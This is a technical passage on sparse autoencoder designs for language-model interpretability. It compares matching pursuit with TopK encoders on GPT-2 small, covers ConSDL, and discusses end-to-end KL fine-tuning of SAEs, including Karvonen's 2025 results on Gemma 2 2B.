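These encoders have a serious drawback for circuit analysis. An analyst can compute one latent's contribution to another from the weights only if the second latent has a single encoder direction. When the encoder uses a hidden layer or a search, whether a latent is active depends on the input in a more complicated way, so the analyst would have to explain the encoder as well as the model.

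A search is even less suitable for transcoders because it needs the vector that the dictionary reconstructs, which for a transcoder is the MLP's output. A transcoder that used this output to choose its latents would be an SAE on the output, and would no longer predict the output from the MLP's input.

### Matching pursuit on GPT-2 small

Searching for latents during training can reduce the error much more than searching after training, because the decoder can adapt to the search. Matching pursuit, like gradient pursuit, picks latents one at a time, choosing each to fit the error left by the earlier ones.

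Choi and colleagues compared SAEs of this kind with TopK SAEs on layer-9 activations of GPT-2 small. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. These are the results at an L0 of 32:

| Width | R², TopK | R², matching pursuit | Duplicates, TopK | Duplicates, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 27 | 517 |
| 6,144 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 91 | 1,292 |
| 12,288 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 205 | 3,033 |

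Making the TopK dictionary four times as wide reduced the unexplained variance from 11% to 8%. A matching pursuit encoder left 2% unexplained at the narrowest width, while TopK dictionaries with four times as many active latents left 5 to 6%. On this model, changing the encoder reduced the average error far more than widening the dictionary did.

Much of the added width was wasted, though. The share of duplicates, meaning latents with almost the same decoder direction as another latent, rose from 17% at the narrowest width to 25% at the widest. The remaining latents were less useful individually than TopK's. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used the single best latent averaged 0.67 with matching pursuit and 0.75 with TopK, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison used the widest dictionaries and an L0 of about 128.

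Runs from different seeds also used the latents differently. At the widest setting and an L0 of 32, matching pursuit recovered directions slightly more consistently than TopK did, but the activations of matched latents had an average correlation of only 0.48, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Two analysts with similar dictionaries could therefore see different latents activate on the same prompt.

The source of matching pursuit's lower error is unclear. The method had a similar advantage on Pythia-160M but almost none on two vision models. One explanation may be that language models have a few activations with extremely large norms at the start of a text, which can dominate R² and which matching pursuit's search may fit better. Another may be that matching pursuit combines the wrong directions more effectively. In the artificial data with 12,288 equally common features, it reached an R² of 0.57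 compared with 0.40 for TopK, although both recovered the true directions equally badly.

Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, supports this second possibility. It searches for each code with FISTA, readjusts the strengths of the chosen latents, and penalises similar latents that are active together. In the artificial data, it recovered the true directions almost perfectly, even with 12,288 features. On GPT-2 small, it produced very few duplicates and more consistent activations than TopK, but its R² was about the same. So the method that best recovered known features did not have the lowest error on a real model. ConSDL takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues have tested it only on small models.

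### Training on the model's predictions

The designs so far aim to reconstruct activations more accurately. Training can instead aim to reduce how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end SAEs in 2024 to do this. Their training method replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting prediction with the original. In the version that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, the KL divergence between the two predictions is the entire training loss.

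An SAE trained on KL alone can reconstruct activations poorly and still get a low loss, because different activations can lead the model to the same prediction. Braun and colleagues therefore trained on KL and squared error together. This takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training, because every step needs extra passes through the language model.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage is enough. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

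½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

For each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL, so both terms have the same size. This final stage reduced the rise in the model's loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at k = 20.

Other small corrections had much the same effect. One method leaves the SAE unchanged and fine-tunes the language model around it, so the analyst studies a slightly different model. Another adds a small linear map or MLP after the SAE's encoder. These additions achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE, but added little when Karvonen combined them with fine-tuning. Even a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE achieved more than half of the gain. He concludes that training on squared error leaves a common source of error that is easy to correct. An adjustment this small could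 hardly supply thousands of missing features, so a wider dictionary is probably not the right remedy for this part of the damage.

Karvonen expects the method to help circuit analysis by reducing the influence of error nodes. That influence depends on the direction of the error as well as its length. Suppose the output responds only to the first coordinate of an activation, and the error changes from (3, 4) to (0.5, 5). The error is now slightly longer, so FVU would not improve. But its influence has fallen from 3 to 0.5, so the graph would have a much smaller error node.

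Fine-tuning had mixed effects on the latents themselves. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs gave better single-latent classifiers and made it easier to change one attribute of a subject, such as the country a city is in, without affecting others. But they were worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier. Training on predictions also creates a risk specific to circuits, because it rewards a latent for pushing later layers towards the right answer even if the original model reaches that answer by another route.

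Pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the neurons. Karvonen's results with adapters suggest that transcoders would also gain from such a map, which would narrow the neurons' lead.
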